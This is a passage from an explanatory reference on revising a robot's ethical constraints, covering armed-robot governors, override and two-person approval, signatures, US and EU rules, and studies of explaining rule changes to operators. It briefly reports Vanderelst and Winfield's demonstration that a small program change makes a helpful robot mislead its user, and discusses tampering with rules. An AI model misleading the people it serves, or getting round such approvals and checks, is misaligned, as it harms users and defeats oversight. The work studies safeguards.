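Doubling the number of clauses makes evaluation take about four times as long. With around 300 clauses, evaluation took up to about 300 milliseconds. The rehabilitation robot has 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to limit its revisions. If the rule set kept growing, people would probably lose track of the rules long before the software became too slow.

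The researchers tested only enforcement. They didn't compare the robot's behaviour before and after a revision, or study how a change affects patients. Random cases can also miss rare combinations of conditions. If a fault appears only when ten independent conditions are all true, and each is true half the time, 750 random cases have about a 48% chance of missing it.

For a set this small, engineers could test every combination instead. The nine rules use about 23 yes-or-no conditions, which gives $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, combinations. At 1.68 milliseconds each, testing one version of the set would take about four hours. Engineers could run the old and new versions overnight and give reviewers the complete list of changed responses, grouped by the rule responsible. They would have to test deadlines and the order of events separately, because each combination describes only a single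 moment.

### Validating and rehearsing a mission

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, has developed a way to check whole missions for unmanned vehicles. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area or taking a water sample. A goal can end because the vehicle succeeds, fails or is about to violate a constraint, and the chart specifies what the vehicle does next in each case. Imminent violations are separate from failures because they often call for a different next step.

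Before launch, a program compares the mission with a formal description of the vehicle, which lists the goals the vehicle can carry out and the constraints whose violation it can detect in advance. Suppose commanders add a constraint that a submarine must stay away from fishing nets, but the submarine has no sensor that can detect them. The program would reject the mission for that vehicle because it can't follow the constraint. The other methods could easily miss this mistake, since the constraint is clear and conflicts with nothing.

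The check relies on people to describe the vehicle correctly. The formal model also leaves out the conditions that determine when a violation is imminent, so developers and commanders have to describe these in text and diagrams. Changing the safe distance to a net from 100 metres to 10 in those documents would not change the result of the formal check.

OWL, the language behind the model, causes problems of its own. It comes from work on the web, where a missing fact may be recorded somewhere else, so a program using it doesn't treat missing information as false. If a mission must have a starting goal and someone forgets to enter one, the program may infer that an unnamed starting goal exists instead of reporting an error. It may also treat two goals with different names as the same goal. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another language that would avoid these problems.

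People can also rehearse the mission. In the group's software, a person plays the part of the vehicle. The program displays a goal, the person enters how it ended, and the program displays the next one. A mission with five goals and three outcomes each has at most $3^5 = 243$ paths, and a team could test them all. With twenty goals, there could be about 3.5 billion. The next goal depends only on the current goal and how it ended, so the team could still test each of the 60 branches once. The group also runs missions in a physical simulation with a three-dimensional display, which can reveal problems such as a search pattern that takes the vehicle too close to a hazard.

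The rehabilitation centre could rehearse the new door rule in a few minutes without special software. One nurse would read out the robot's responses while another played a patient who wants privacy in a warm room. If the "patient" said nothing when the robot asked about the door, the nurses would notice that the rule doesn't cover silence. The truth table has no row for silence, and the automatic checks would miss the gap unless someone had already thought to include it.

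## Who may approve a change, and what does the law require?

The nurses' rehearsal might lead to a better door rule, but someone must approve the rule before the robot may use it. In the Georgia Tech design for armed robots, the number of people who must agree depends on what they want to change.

| Change | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New or revised standing constraint | Two authorised people | Until somebody changes it again |
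| Mission constraint | The commander who authorises the mission and the operator who accepts it | One mission |
| Override that permits a blocked shot | Two authorised people | Not specified |
| Override that stops the robot from firing | The operator alone | Not specified |

### Standing and mission constraints

The stricter rule for standing constraints makes sense, since a bad constraint affects every later mission. But the rule applies to new prohibitions as well as deletions, so it could delay an urgent ban, such as one on strikes near a field hospital that has just moved. Commanders could avoid the delay by adding the ban as a mission constraint, because the robot's short-term memory can hold prohibitions as well as obligations. Two people could approve it as a standing constraint later.

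Mission obligations authorise the robot to use force, yet they don't need a second key. There are therefore fewer formal safeguards against a badly worded order to attack than against a change to the ban on attacking cultural sites. This is partly justified, because a single applicable prohibition blocks an attack no matter how many obligations require it. Protecting the prohibitions limits the damage a bad order can do, except in situations that no prohibition covers.

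A rehabilitation centre could apply the two-person rule to all its changes. A nurse and an engineer would probably make a better pair than two nurses, because the nurse could judge whether the new response suits the patients and the engineer could check that the formal condition matches the words.

### Setting the governor aside

When people override the governor, they temporarily set aside its decision in one situation without revising the rules for later missions. Drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who examined whether anyone may ever break the laws of war, Arkin and colleagues concluded that the robot should always obey those laws, but that humans might set them aside when facing an "imminent catastrophe". The robot then counts as an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous machine.

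When the operator acknowledges the constraints that a blocked shot would violate, the interface shows an explanation of each violation, any expert opinion on similar cases and, on request, the relevant law. The two authorised people then each send a coded message, in a fixed order.

The system notifies military lawyers and international authorities only after accepting the override, which is too late to prevent the shot. Arkin and colleagues expect the notice to work as a deterrent, since operators are likely to consider a decision more carefully if they know that lawyers will hear of it at once.

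Arkin and colleagues suggest that the two key holders should ideally be the operator and their immediate superior. This may weaken the second key as a safeguard, because a subordinate may find it hard to refuse a superior who wants to fire. An officer outside that chain of command would be more independent, though probably slower to reach.

The published design is also unclear about how much an override changes. The override is described as reversing the governor's permission to fire, but the operator can also remove the violated constraints. If the operator removes the cultural-site prohibition to allow one shot at a cemetery, the robot will still lack that prohibition when it finds its next target beside a mosque, so the override will have revised its constraints in the middle of a mission. It would be safer to limit each override to one target and a short period, after which the governor's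 decision applies again.

The command to stop firing skips all these steps, because the robot might fire while the operator is reading an explanation or looking for a second person.

Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that operators couldn't make the robot violate the laws of war. The robot would then also hold its fire in the kind of catastrophe Walzer had in mind. This drawback seems minor in most cases, because soldiers convinced that they must break the rules can usually use a weapon they control directly. Leaving the override out also improves security, because an intruder would have no such command to misuse.

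### Are readable rules easier to corrupt?

Making a robot's rules easy to correct also makes them easy to corrupt. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argued that building an ethical robot makes it easier to build an unethical one. They demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots in a guessing game. One stood in for a human player. The other, its assistant, knew the right answer and normally helped. After a very small change to its program, the assistant competed with the player or misled it.

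A helpful robot has to predict what people will do and know what they want, and it can use the same abilities against them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent the misuse of robots and that governance backed by legislation is necessary.

Their experiments show how little work a harmful change takes for someone who already has full access to the program, but not how hard it is to get that access. Unlike a robot with an ethical governor, the assistant also had no list of separate constraints and instead scored each predicted outcome. The objection still applies to written constraints, perhaps more strongly, since an intruder can find the relevant rule as easily as a reviewer can.

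However, readable rules also help the people who protect the robot. If somebody deletes a prohibition, comparing the rules with the approved set reveals the deletion. Anyone can also see what the deletion allows, which isn't true of a change to a neural network's weights.

The governor's two-part test gives some further protection. If someone erases the entire constraint set, no obligation remains to authorise an attack, so the robot doesn't fire. The rehabilitation robot has no comparable default, and if its rules were erased, its ordinary mission software would presumably keep running without the exceptions that protect patients.

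### Keys, signatures and logs

Engineers usually restrict who can change the rules and make unauthorised changes visible. Any system that accepts new rules over a network needs these protections, including SLEEC@run.time, which lets people upload a new rule model while the robot is working.

Digital signatures can enforce two-person approval. Software first calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the constraint set $C$, written $h(C)$. Each approver signs the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else holds, which produces the signatures $s_1$ and $s_2$. The robot stores the matching public keys, $k_1$ and $k_2$, and starts a mission only if both signatures are valid:

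$$\text{Verify}(k_1, h(C), s_1)\ \wedge\ \text{Verify}(k_2, h(C), s_2).$$

Changing even one character of a constraint changes the fingerprint, so both checks fail. The robot should also reject versions older than its current one, because an old set with a known fault still has valid signatures. To return to an old set, people can sign it again under a new version number.

The approvers also need to sign the perception software and any adjustable settings. If they sign only the text of the rules, somebody could change the robot's behaviour without invalidating the signatures.

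A change log should record who changed each constraint, when and why, and who approved the change. If every entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, anyone with a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can detect changes to old entries. A reviewer who finds a ban on strikes near homes can also use the log to check whether the ban was a temporary measure to compensate for bad sensors, and whether engineers have since replaced those sensors.

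Vanderelst and Winfield considered a related measure, in which the robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if the check fails. They thought this feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers. They are surely right about designers, since a manufacturer that wants a harmful robot can approve harmful rules or leave out the check. But for a hospital, the more common danger is probably a hurried employee changing a rule without permission. Signatures deal with that quite well, although they can't show that an approved rule is a good one.

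### US policy on armed systems

In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It is an internal directive, not a statute, but the armed forces must follow it. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as a survey submarine with a constraint about fishing nets.

The directive requires the armed forces to test and evaluate any change to a system after its initial operational testing. They must also watch for changes in the environment that require more testing, so a robot whose constraints haven't changed might need new tests when it moves from open desert to a city. Modifications also need a legal review, and designers must include appropriate protection against tampering.

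Larger changes can require approval from senior officials. Unless an exemption applies, three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. A modified version must repeat this process if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it.

Adding one constraint could make senior approval necessary. The directive exempts some weapons that defend a base against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, as long as they select only equipment as targets. Suppose such a weapon may shoot down drones, and a commander adds an obligation to fire at people who approach the fence. The weapon no longer qualifies for the exemption, so the commander needs senior approval first.

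It is less clear whether every new mission constraint counts as a change to the system. If it did, each new set of orders would require testing, which would make the Georgia Tech design almost unusable. A more practical reading is that the original tests and approval cover a range of missions, and orders within that range are ordinary use. Testers would then need to check the limits of that range in advance, including unusual combinations of constraints.

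The directive requires retesting, but it does less to keep operators informed. The interface must give trained operators clear feedback about the system's status, and the armed forces must periodically review training so that operators understand what the system can and can't do. An operator would probably hear about a major change this way. But the directive's policy and list of responsibilities don't require anyone to explain each change to the operator before the next mission, so the directive doesn't guarantee the second premise of the 2009 claim.

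### The 2026 revision

These requirements come from the 2023 text. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

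The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a military AI system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A drone's manufacturer, for example, must not be able to rewrite the drone's prohibitions on its own. This protects the government's control over the rules, but the operator could still be unaware of a change the government knows about.

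The memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable a system that troops depend on. If the manufacturer runs Vanderelst and Winfield's secure server, it could ground a drone by refusing to authenticate its rules. Having the drone check signatures itself avoids this problem, as long as the government holds the keys.

Congress has also considered changes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard already in the directive. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter more for explicit constraints, because mission planning produces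 the orders that mission constraints are based on. If planners used AI to draft those orders, the directive might cover the drafting as well as the weapon.

### The UN talks

As of 4 September 2026, talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had created no binding duty to retest a modified autonomous weapon or to tell its operator about the change. As countries met for talks that day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported doubts that they would agree on international rules (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

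Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many countries to review whether a new weapon is lawful. The article doesn't mention modifications, so whether it covers a revised constraint set depends on when a modified weapon counts as new. It also doesn't require anyone to inform the operator.

### European law for civilian robots

A care robot in the European Union is subject to product safety law. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that learn. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve.

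Other parts of the regulation apply more directly to written constraints. They forbid the machine or its operators from changing a control system's settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. They also require a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, which must remain available for five years after each upload.

A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates or increases a risk serious enough to require certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. A rehabilitation centre that rewrote a safety rule could take on these duties. The operator may receive new instructions as a result of the reassessment, but the regulation imposes no general duty to explain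 each revision before the robot's next use.

Similarly, the EU AI Act (2024/1689), as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to an AI system that it classes as high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

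Assessing possible changes in advance could make revisions much easier. If the rehabilitation robot's provider had assessed every limit from 24 to 28 degrees Celsius above which a room counts as too warm, staff could probably move the limit within that range without a new assessment. A new hedge clause about patients with low blood sugar would be harder to plan for, because people usually write such exceptions after an unexpected event.

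The Act may not apply to the constraint set alone. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, and the ethical governor fits that description fairly well. A robot that combines such rules with learned perception is more likely to count as an AI system, though not necessarily a high-risk one. The Act also excludes systems made exclusively for military use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so care providers need to check which dates apply to them.

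The Act does more than the Machinery Regulation to make planned changes known. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe any changes that the provider determined in advance. But these instructions go to the deployer, which would be the rehabilitation centre, and they don't show when a change has been made. The nurse who starts the morning shift could still be unaware that the robot's temperature limit changed overnight.

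## How are the changes explained to the operator before deployment?

If the law lets staff change a temperature limit overnight without telling the nurse on the next shift, the robot's own interface has to pass on the news. In the Georgia Tech design for armed robots, this is the job of the responsibility advisor. Arkin and colleagues built a partial version in 2009 as part of MissionLab, their software for planning robot missions. It doesn't release a mission until the operator has gone through five steps:

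1. The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of latest training. A server checks these details and confirms that the operator may run the mission.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. They can read each mission's summary and history, compare it with others and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the operator accepts each one.
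4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts each of those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the constraints to the ethical governor.

An operator who refuses one of the constraints doesn't reach the final screen, so operators can either send the robot with its whole constraint set or not send it. An operator who thinks a revision is a mistake has to raise it with the people who approved it.

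### All the obligations, but only the changed prohibitions

Each obligation comes from the orders for a single mission, so operators can't learn it in training. The explanation of each obligation has to show why military necessity exists, how the robot decides that someone is a combatant, and how it chooses a proportionate response to a threat.

Operators already know most of the prohibitions from their training. If the advisor repeated all of them before every launch, operators could easily overlook the one that changed last week.

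The training date is a slightly awkward baseline, though. If an operator trains in January and accepts a changed prohibition in February, the advisor will show that prohibition again before every mission until the operator's next training. Some repetition probably helps people remember, but by autumn the list could contain fifteen changes, with nothing to distinguish yesterday's from the rest. The advisor could fix this by also storing the date when the operator last accepted each constraint and marking any that have changed since. The same mark would help with obligations, because an operator who runs the same patrol every week sees the full list each time, and a reworded obligation looks just like the others.

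Deleted prohibitions are a more serious problem. The description of the prototype mentions changed and added prohibitions, but not deleted ones. A deleted prohibition has no current text to display, so software that checks only the current constraint set would miss it. Yet a deletion can permit new attacks, so the operator needs to know about it. The design's general requirements cover "any updates" to the prohibitions, so this may only be an omission in the description. A safe version would compare the old set with the new one and show the deleted text crossed out.

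### Written acceptance and second opinions

The design requires operators to acknowledge in writing that they understand the consequences of changes to the standing constraints, which is a higher standard than having read the text. The prototype doesn't quite meet this standard, because the operator accepts each changed prohibition with a click and types their name only once, at the end, for the whole mission. A record of those clicks would show which screens the operator saw, but not what they expected the robot to do differently.

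Arkin and colleagues wanted operators to be able to examine each obligation in as much detail as they like, from a short explanation to its justification and any expert opinion. The constraint record can supply the descriptions and the law behind each rule, but not the reason for its latest revision. The advisor would have to take that reason from a change log. For example, an operator who reads a new ban on strikes near homes would want to know whether it followed a civilian death or a change in the law.

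The advisor also shows past cases. In the prototype, each obligation comes with case studies from the news, each with a summary, a longer description, the applicable laws of war and a relevance rating. The full design would also retrieve earlier missions, by humans as well as robots, along with ethicists' verdicts on them. The operator might have to enter extra details about the mission to find similar ones, and would have to confirm having read the verdicts. The researchers describe this as a "second or third opinion" that could keep people from repeating old mistakes.

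An operator can learn something from a case that isn't in the text of a rule. Someone who reads that the robot must not attack cultural property may not think of cemeteries, but will after reading about the Taliban funeral. However, a revision can make old cases misleading. If ethicists previously approved a strike that a new prohibition would block, an operator who reads their verdict may expect the robot to fire. Reviewers could rerun the governor on the stored cases after each revision and label those with a new result. A new constraint may have no earlier cases, but the incident that led to it would be a good first one.

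In their trial, the researchers checked that the advisor shows the right constraints, but an operator who has read them may still not know what the robot will do.

### Understanding the words without foreseeing the behaviour

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can predict a robot's behaviour from its rules. They showed 62 people a simulated game of capture the flag on a grid, with rules for the blue team's movements. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Participants decided whether the rules guaranteed a win for blue, allowed blue to lose, or were impossible to follow. Each person judged 30 cases and received a small payment for every correct answer.

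Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing at random among the three answers. But half the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who always chose that answer would have been right about half the time, more often than the average participant.

Some cases appeared as formulas, some as decision trees and some in English. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

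Participants usually recognised good rules, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped when they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allowed. An operator might similarly check a revised constraint only against the situation it was written for, and accept it because it works there.

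The participants were new to the task and had less at stake than a real operator, so their scores don't predict how well a trained officer or nurse would do. Practice doesn't seem to solve the problem quickly, though. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who had active learning, people who also had feedback and people who had neither.

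Ordinary words can cause trouble too, and "unless" is a good example. Some formal versions of SLEEC rules treat "$p$ unless $q$" as "$p$ or $q$". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that this leads to inconsistencies once a rule has two exceptions, because the following formulas are not equivalent:

$$p \vee q \vee r \qquad\text{and}\qquad (p \vee q) \wedge (p \vee r).$$

Let $p$ be the default response and let $q$ and $r$ be the exceptions. If the robot doesn't give its default response, the formula on the left requires at least one of the exceptions to be true, while the formula on the right requires both.

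The door rule at the rehabilitation centre is easy to misread in a similar way. A nurse who understands every word of its new clause could still reasonably expect the robot to ask about the door in every overheated room, but it asks only when the patient also wants privacy.

### Comparing the robot's choice with an alternative

A contrastive explanation can make the robot's behaviour clearer by comparing its choice with something else it could have done, answering a question of the form "why A rather than B?". *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) introduces a procedure that answers such questions about the ethics of a robot's plan.

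Their system gives a moral value $u$ to every action and every fact about the outcome. A negative value means that the action or fact is bad. The system can then judge a plan by any of three ethical principles:

- Under deontology, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if no outcome that the robot could reach has a higher total value.
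- Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible if it doesn't cause any bad fact.

The researchers illustrate the procedure with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. They give the deaths of the five a value of −5 and their survival +5, and the death of the one person −1 and that person's survival +1. Neither pulling the lever nor refraining is good or bad in itself. Pulling the lever leads to a total of $5 - 1 = 4$ and refraining leads to $-5 + 1 = -4$, which gives these verdicts:

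| Principle | Pull the lever | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Permissible |

Suppose a planning system that follows the do-no-harm principle advises a railway worker to refrain, and the worker doesn't understand why. The procedure has six steps:

1. The worker asks why the plan is to refrain rather than to pull the lever, and selects the do-no-harm principle.
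2. The system adds two requirements to the planning problem, namely that the plan includes pulling the lever and that it satisfies the principle.
3. The system searches for such a plan. None exists here, so it drops the principle and finds a plan that only includes pulling the lever.
4. It works out why each plan is permissible or impermissible.
5. It puts the reasons side by side. Refraining is permissible because the worker's action doesn't cause the five deaths, while pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of the one person.
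6. The worker can ask again, with a different alternative or a different principle.

In the researchers' example, the worker then asks the same question under utilitarianism. The answer is that refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism. This is true but easy to misread, because it applies a different principle to each plan and leaves out that utilitarianism forbids refraining. An operator's interface should compare both plans under the same principle.

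The fourth step distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is sufficient to make it impermissible under deontology, but both must be removed to make it permissible. This distinction matters when constraints change. Suppose two prohibitions block a strike, one protecting a nearby mosque and the other a nearby clinic. An operator who hears only about the mosque may believe that removing that prohibition would allow the strike.

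Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online and analysed the answers of 245 people. Each participant read one explanation of a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, based on one of the three principles, in either a contrastive or a non-contrastive version. They then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to stop the train is to push a man off a bridge. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing him than those who had read either of the others.

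Deontology and utilitarianism both permit pulling the lever but disagree about pushing the man, so participants who only repeated the robot's earlier verdict would have made the same prediction in both groups. The participants must therefore have learned something from the reasons. However, the contrastive versions did not work significantly better than the others. The researchers suggest that people may fill in the contrast themselves. The study covered only a few simple principles and one type of dilemma.

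When a rule has changed, the obvious contrast is the robot's old behaviour, but people may find this harder to supply because they would have to remember it. For the door rule, the question would be "why does the robot ask about the door rather than close it and start?" Under the do-no-harm principle, the answer would be that closing the door and starting could cause the patient to exercise in an overheated room, while asking does not. Krarup and colleagues' system handles questions about which actions a plan includes and in what order, so it could probably represent this one. But someone would first have to mark exercising in an overheated room as a bad fact. Otherwise, the system would not identify anything wrong with the old behaviour and could not explain the change.

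Waiting for questions is also a problem because an operator who doesn't know that a rule has changed has no reason to ask about it. Software could instead automatically generate a comparison for every situation in which the robot's response has changed. This would produce a short, useful list after one revision, but after thirty the operator would need a way to find the comparisons that matter for the next mission.

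### Finding what the operator needs to learn

Model reconciliation chooses what to explain based on what the person already believes. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people find a robot's plan strange when their idea of the robot and its task differs from the robot's own model. An explanation should then correct only the differences that matter.

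Write $M^R$ for the robot's model, $M^H$ for the human's model and $\pi$ for the robot's plan, which is the cheapest one according to $M^R$. If $\pi$ is not the cheapest plan according to $M^H$, the person will expect the robot to do something else. An explanation $E$ is a set of corrections to $M^H$, all of which must agree with the robot's model. The smallest adequate explanation is

$$E^{*} = \arg\min_{E} |E| \quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi,\, M^H + E) = C^{*}(M^H + E),$$

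where $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of the plan according to model $M$ and $C^{*}(M)$ is the cost of the best plan according to that model. In other words, the person learns the fewest facts that make the robot's plan look like the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation.

In their example, a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, has to carry a block to another place. The human expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, but the robot tucks in its arm before moving. The human doesn't know three facts: the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves, it must lower its torso before it moves, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The first fact is enough to explain the plan.

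But this explanation can stop working if the human learns more. Suppose they later learn that the robot must lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking in the arm does this. They will then expect an extra step, and the robot's plan will seem wrong again. The researchers therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation as the smallest one that keeps working no matter which of the remaining facts the human learns later. For the Fetch, it contains two facts, that the robot must lower its torso before moving and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

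In computer tests, the researchers removed parts of the human's model at random and measured how many corrections each kind of explanation needed:

| Planning problem | All differences | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

The saving was large for the first two problems and small or absent for logistics, where nearly every difference affected the plan. Searching for the monotonic explanations took between nine seconds and just over an hour. An hour would be acceptable overnight, but not while an operator waits to launch.

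Chakraborti and colleagues later tested the idea with people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*. The robot and its human commander had maps of a disaster site that disagreed about where rubble blocked the way. In one part, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes to a teammate. Most gave all the differences between the maps when they could explain freely, and gave something like the minimal explanation only when the researchers asked them to be brief. In the other part, 27 people played the commander and usually judged the robot's route correctly after seeing an explanation.

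However, the commanders didn't ask for an explanation in about 40% of the cases where the robot's route was not the best one on their own map. They lost a few points for asking, which may have discouraged some of them. Even so, this is a good reason for the responsibility advisor to present changes without being asked.

### Filtering a long list of changes

Model reconciliation concerns plans, but the same idea could sort a list of revised constraints. Let $K$ be the constraint set that the operator last accepted, $N$ the new set and $D$ the list of changes between them. Let $S$ be the situations that could come up on the next mission, and write $R_X(s)$ for the robot's response in situation $s$ under constraint set $X$. The operator needs to learn the smallest set of changes $E \subseteq D$ such that

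$$R_{K+E}(s) = R_N(s) \quad\text{for every } s \in S.$$

An operator who knows the old rules and these changes can work out how the robot will respond in every expected situation. This version compares responses and doesn't require the robot's plan to be optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether explanations need to show that a plan is optimal, partly because no algorithm can always find the optimal plan when a system combines separate actions with continuously changing quantities.

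Suppose twelve of a care robot's rules have changed since a nurse's last shift, and seven of them apply only at mealtimes. If today's shift includes no meals, the filter would leave at most five changes for the nurse to read first.

The smallest set of changes can be fragile here too. Suppose commanders delete a prohibition on attacks near schools and add one on attacks near any public building. The only public building in the next mission's area is a school. The robot will refuse to attack near it under either the old set of constraints or the new one, so the smallest set of changes is empty. But if a colleague mentions that the school prohibition is gone, the operator will wrongly conclude that the robot may attack there. The monotonic version avoids this by including the new prohibition on attacks near public buildings.

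The filter also depends on a forecast of the mission. If commanders send a drone to patrol open water and then divert it over a town, changes that seemed irrelevant at launch may matter. In addition, the 2009 claim depends on explaining every change, and a filter that dropped some would break that condition. It is therefore better to show every change and use the filter only to sort them, with those that affect the next mission first.

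Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot knows the human's model, which is usually unrealistic. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating it from past interactions. Explicit constraints make this easier, because the advisor can store which version each operator learned in training and which changes they accepted later. Operators forget, however, so the record may not match what they currently remember. If several nurses with different training dates share a robot, one notice may have to work for all of them. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes earlier work by Sreedharan on explanations that are valid for a range of possible human models.

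There may also be more than one smallest set. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. If two changes would explain the robot's behaviour equally well, a nurse would probably rather hear the one about patients than the one about the robot's internal signals.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict where a user's understanding differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own data. Nobody has to write down the user's beliefs in advance. That would be tedious, and users may not realise, for example, that the robot doesn't recognise an object. If a nurse asked why the robot hadn't started a session, such a system might infer that the nurse hadn't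 heard about the new door clause. This would help answer questions during a shift, but letting the model decide which changes to show beforehand would be riskier, since a wrong prediction could move an important change to the bottom of the list.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the robot and the human should correct each other, because neither is likely to start with a complete picture. A nurse reading a change notice may well know something the rule writers missed. The nurse could tell the robot that the thermometer in one room is broken, for example, and the robot could use that fact at once under its existing rules. If the nurse thinks a rule itself is wrong, the comment should go to the reviewers, because otherwise a conversation with the robot could change its constraints without the usual checks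 and approval.

Model reconciliation and contrastive explanation work together fairly naturally, because the first can select the changes an operator needs to learn and the second can show what each change does. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) is an attempt to connect the two methods formally.

### A sample change notice

The notice below was written for this reference to show how these ideas could apply to the revised door rule from De Sanctis and colleagues. It is for a nurse at the start of a shift and assumes that the stray "not" in the published wording has been removed.

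| | Change to the door rule at the start of training |
|---|---|
| What changed | If a patient wants privacy and the room is at 26 °C or above, the robot now asks to keep the door open. This replaces the old exception for physical discomfort. |
| Why | Closing the door for privacy could leave a patient exercising in an overheated room. |
| Where behaviour differs | A patient is ready and wants privacy, and the room is at 27 °C. Before, the robot closed the door and started. Now it asks first. If the patient agrees, it starts with the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts you, and the session doesn't start. The robot also has no special response at the start for a patient in physical discomfort. |
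| What stays the same | Below 26 °C, the robot closes the door for patients who want privacy and starts. If a patient doesn't mind about privacy, the robot starts straight away, even in a room that is too warm. |
| What is uncertain | The rule doesn't say how long the robot waits for an answer, so check on patients who stay silent. No nurse or patient reviewed the new wording. |

The notice takes about a minute to read. Its description of the main change in behaviour comes from the truth table that compares the old and new responses. It includes a sentence about physical discomfort because a list of new clauses would not show that an old one had disappeared. The row on what stays the same includes the case of a warm room with no request for privacy, because people reading the rule are likely to get that case wrong.

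The 27-degree case follows Siu and colleagues' recommendation to show examples of behaviour alongside the rules. They also suggest asking people to pick the correct rule set from several, since people tend to approve any single set they are shown. The notice could apply this by replacing the "accept" box with a short question. For example, if a patient doesn't mind about privacy and the room is at 28 °C, will the robot start the session, ask about the door or alert a nurse?

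The correct answer is that the robot will start the session. The robot could store the nurse's answer with their typed name, which would be better evidence than a click that they understood the consequences. A nurse who expects the robot to ask about the door has misunderstood the rule and should see the explanation again. The reviewers should also see that answer, because asking might well be safer.

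## Do such explanations lead to better operator decisions?

A nurse who correctly answers the question about the 28-degree room has understood the door rule, at least for that case. Researchers have hardly studied whether such explanations also lead people to make better decisions about using the robot. The only direct test of the responsibility advisor appears to be a small feasibility experiment in the 2009 paper by Arkin and colleagues.

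### The 2009 feasibility experiment

One of the experimenters played a naive user who logged on and tried to run a mission. The group had prepared two missions based on real events. In the one based on the Taliban funeral, the advisor showed that the robot had to fire on enemy targets but must not fire on those near cultural property. The other was based on video of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. In this mission, the advisor showed the user's obligations towards prisoners of war.

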